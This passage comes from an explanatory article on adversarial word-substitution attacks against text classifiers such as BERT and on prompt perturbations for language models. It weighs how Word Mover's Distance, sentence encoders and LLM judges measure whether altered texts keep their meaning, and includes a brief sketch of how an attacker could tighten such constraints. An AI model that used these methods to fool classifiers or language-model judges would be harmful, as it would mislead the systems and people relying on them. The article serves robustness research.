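For the four attacks that use counter-fitted embeddings, the share of correct labels was not significantly lower than for the originals, but for the other five attacks it was. This is the best evidence in these studies that embedding distance helps. It doesn't prove that the embeddings made the difference, because the attacks also differ in other ways. IGA and FGA, for example, change at most 20% of the words.

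Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether participants gave the correct label, but changing a larger share made texts more suspicious and less clear. If WMD mostly follows the share of words changed, it should be better at predicting whether a text looks altered than whether it has kept its label. Longer texts or tasks other than sentiment might give different results.

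Their data are public, so other researchers could test this without a new survey. They could compute WMD for every altered text and check whether it predicts the participants' labels better than the change rate does.

### Judging one replacement at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) set a stricter standard in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Crowd workers saw individual replacements with a few words of context and rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. A replacement was acceptable if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"), and a text was valid only if every replacement in it was acceptable.

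About 24% of TextFooler's replacements passed. If a text has three replacements and each has an independent 24% chance of passing, the chance that all three pass is $0.24^3$, or 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues averaged over the actual numbers of replacements and estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's were valid.

The replacements in one text aren't independent, so these figures are rough. They also measure something different from the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, in which 85.9% of TextFooler's texts kept their label. A review with one awkward word fails the stricter test but can still be clearly positive.

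Hauser and colleagues also found that people accepted a replacement more often when the two words had similar counter-fitted vectors, or when the encoder gave the two texts a high similarity. Distance therefore does carry information about meaning, at least for individual words. But a high encoder score did not guarantee high human ratings, since BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks tested and the lowest ratings.

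Some studies report better results. *PromptRobust* (2023) tuned several attacks to preserve the meaning of instructions for language models. Five volunteers then checked 100 altered prompts and found at least 85% acceptable for each type of attack. The quality of adversarial texts depends heavily on how strict the constraints are.

### What researchers use instead of WMD

Most recent attacks measure similarity with a sentence encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder, which shares one of WMD's weaknesses. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, average encoder similarity closely followed average change rate, with a straight line explaining 94% of the variation for text classification and 97% for sentence pairs. These are averages over whole collections, so the encoder may still distinguish between two texts with the same change rate. Jin and colleagues also found the encoder less sensitive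 to changes in meaning when texts were shorter than about 20 words.

TextAttack has no built-in WMD constraint. Its documented semantic constraints are sentence encoders, BERTScore and a limit on the embedding distance between a word and its replacement. The version of BERTScore recommended in the documentation matches words in both directions. The library's overlap constraints include edit distance and two measures of shared word or character sequences. Users can write their own constraints, so WMD would be straightforward to add.

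Researchers have also begun to use language models as judges. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 alongside human raters, and the evaluation of LBA used GPT-4o to check labels and comprehensibility. A language model can detect a missing "not" or a reversed comparison, which WMD can't do reliably. But texts that fool the classifier may also fool the judge. Xu and colleagues found that a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences rated word salad as very acceptable. GPT-4 is far more capable, but its judgements still need checking against people's.

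### What WMD still offers

WMD needs no training beyond the embeddings, which anyone can download for many languages. Sato and colleagues point out that this makes it useful where labelled examples are scarce, or on phones and other small devices that can't run BERT. It also gives the same result every time, and anyone can check the calculation.

The transport plan also shows which words moved and how far. A sentence encoder might give the review with the "sappy motorbike" a similarity of 0.8 without showing what is wrong. The transport plan would probably match "ride" with "motorbike" and "riveting" with "baffling", so a person could see the bad replacements.

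WMD can also compare texts of different lengths, such as a 14-word text and its 11-word paraphrase. TextAttack's limit on word distance can't check such a paraphrase, because it works only when an attack swaps one word for another in the same position.

An attacker could use the transport plan to limit the longest distance that any word moves, as well as the average. This would reject "TahitiNut" in a review of any length, because the rest of the text could no longer dilute the change. It would also reject most insertions of "not", along with many harmless insertions. But it would still allow words to change order, or a word to be replaced by its opposite if their embeddings were close.
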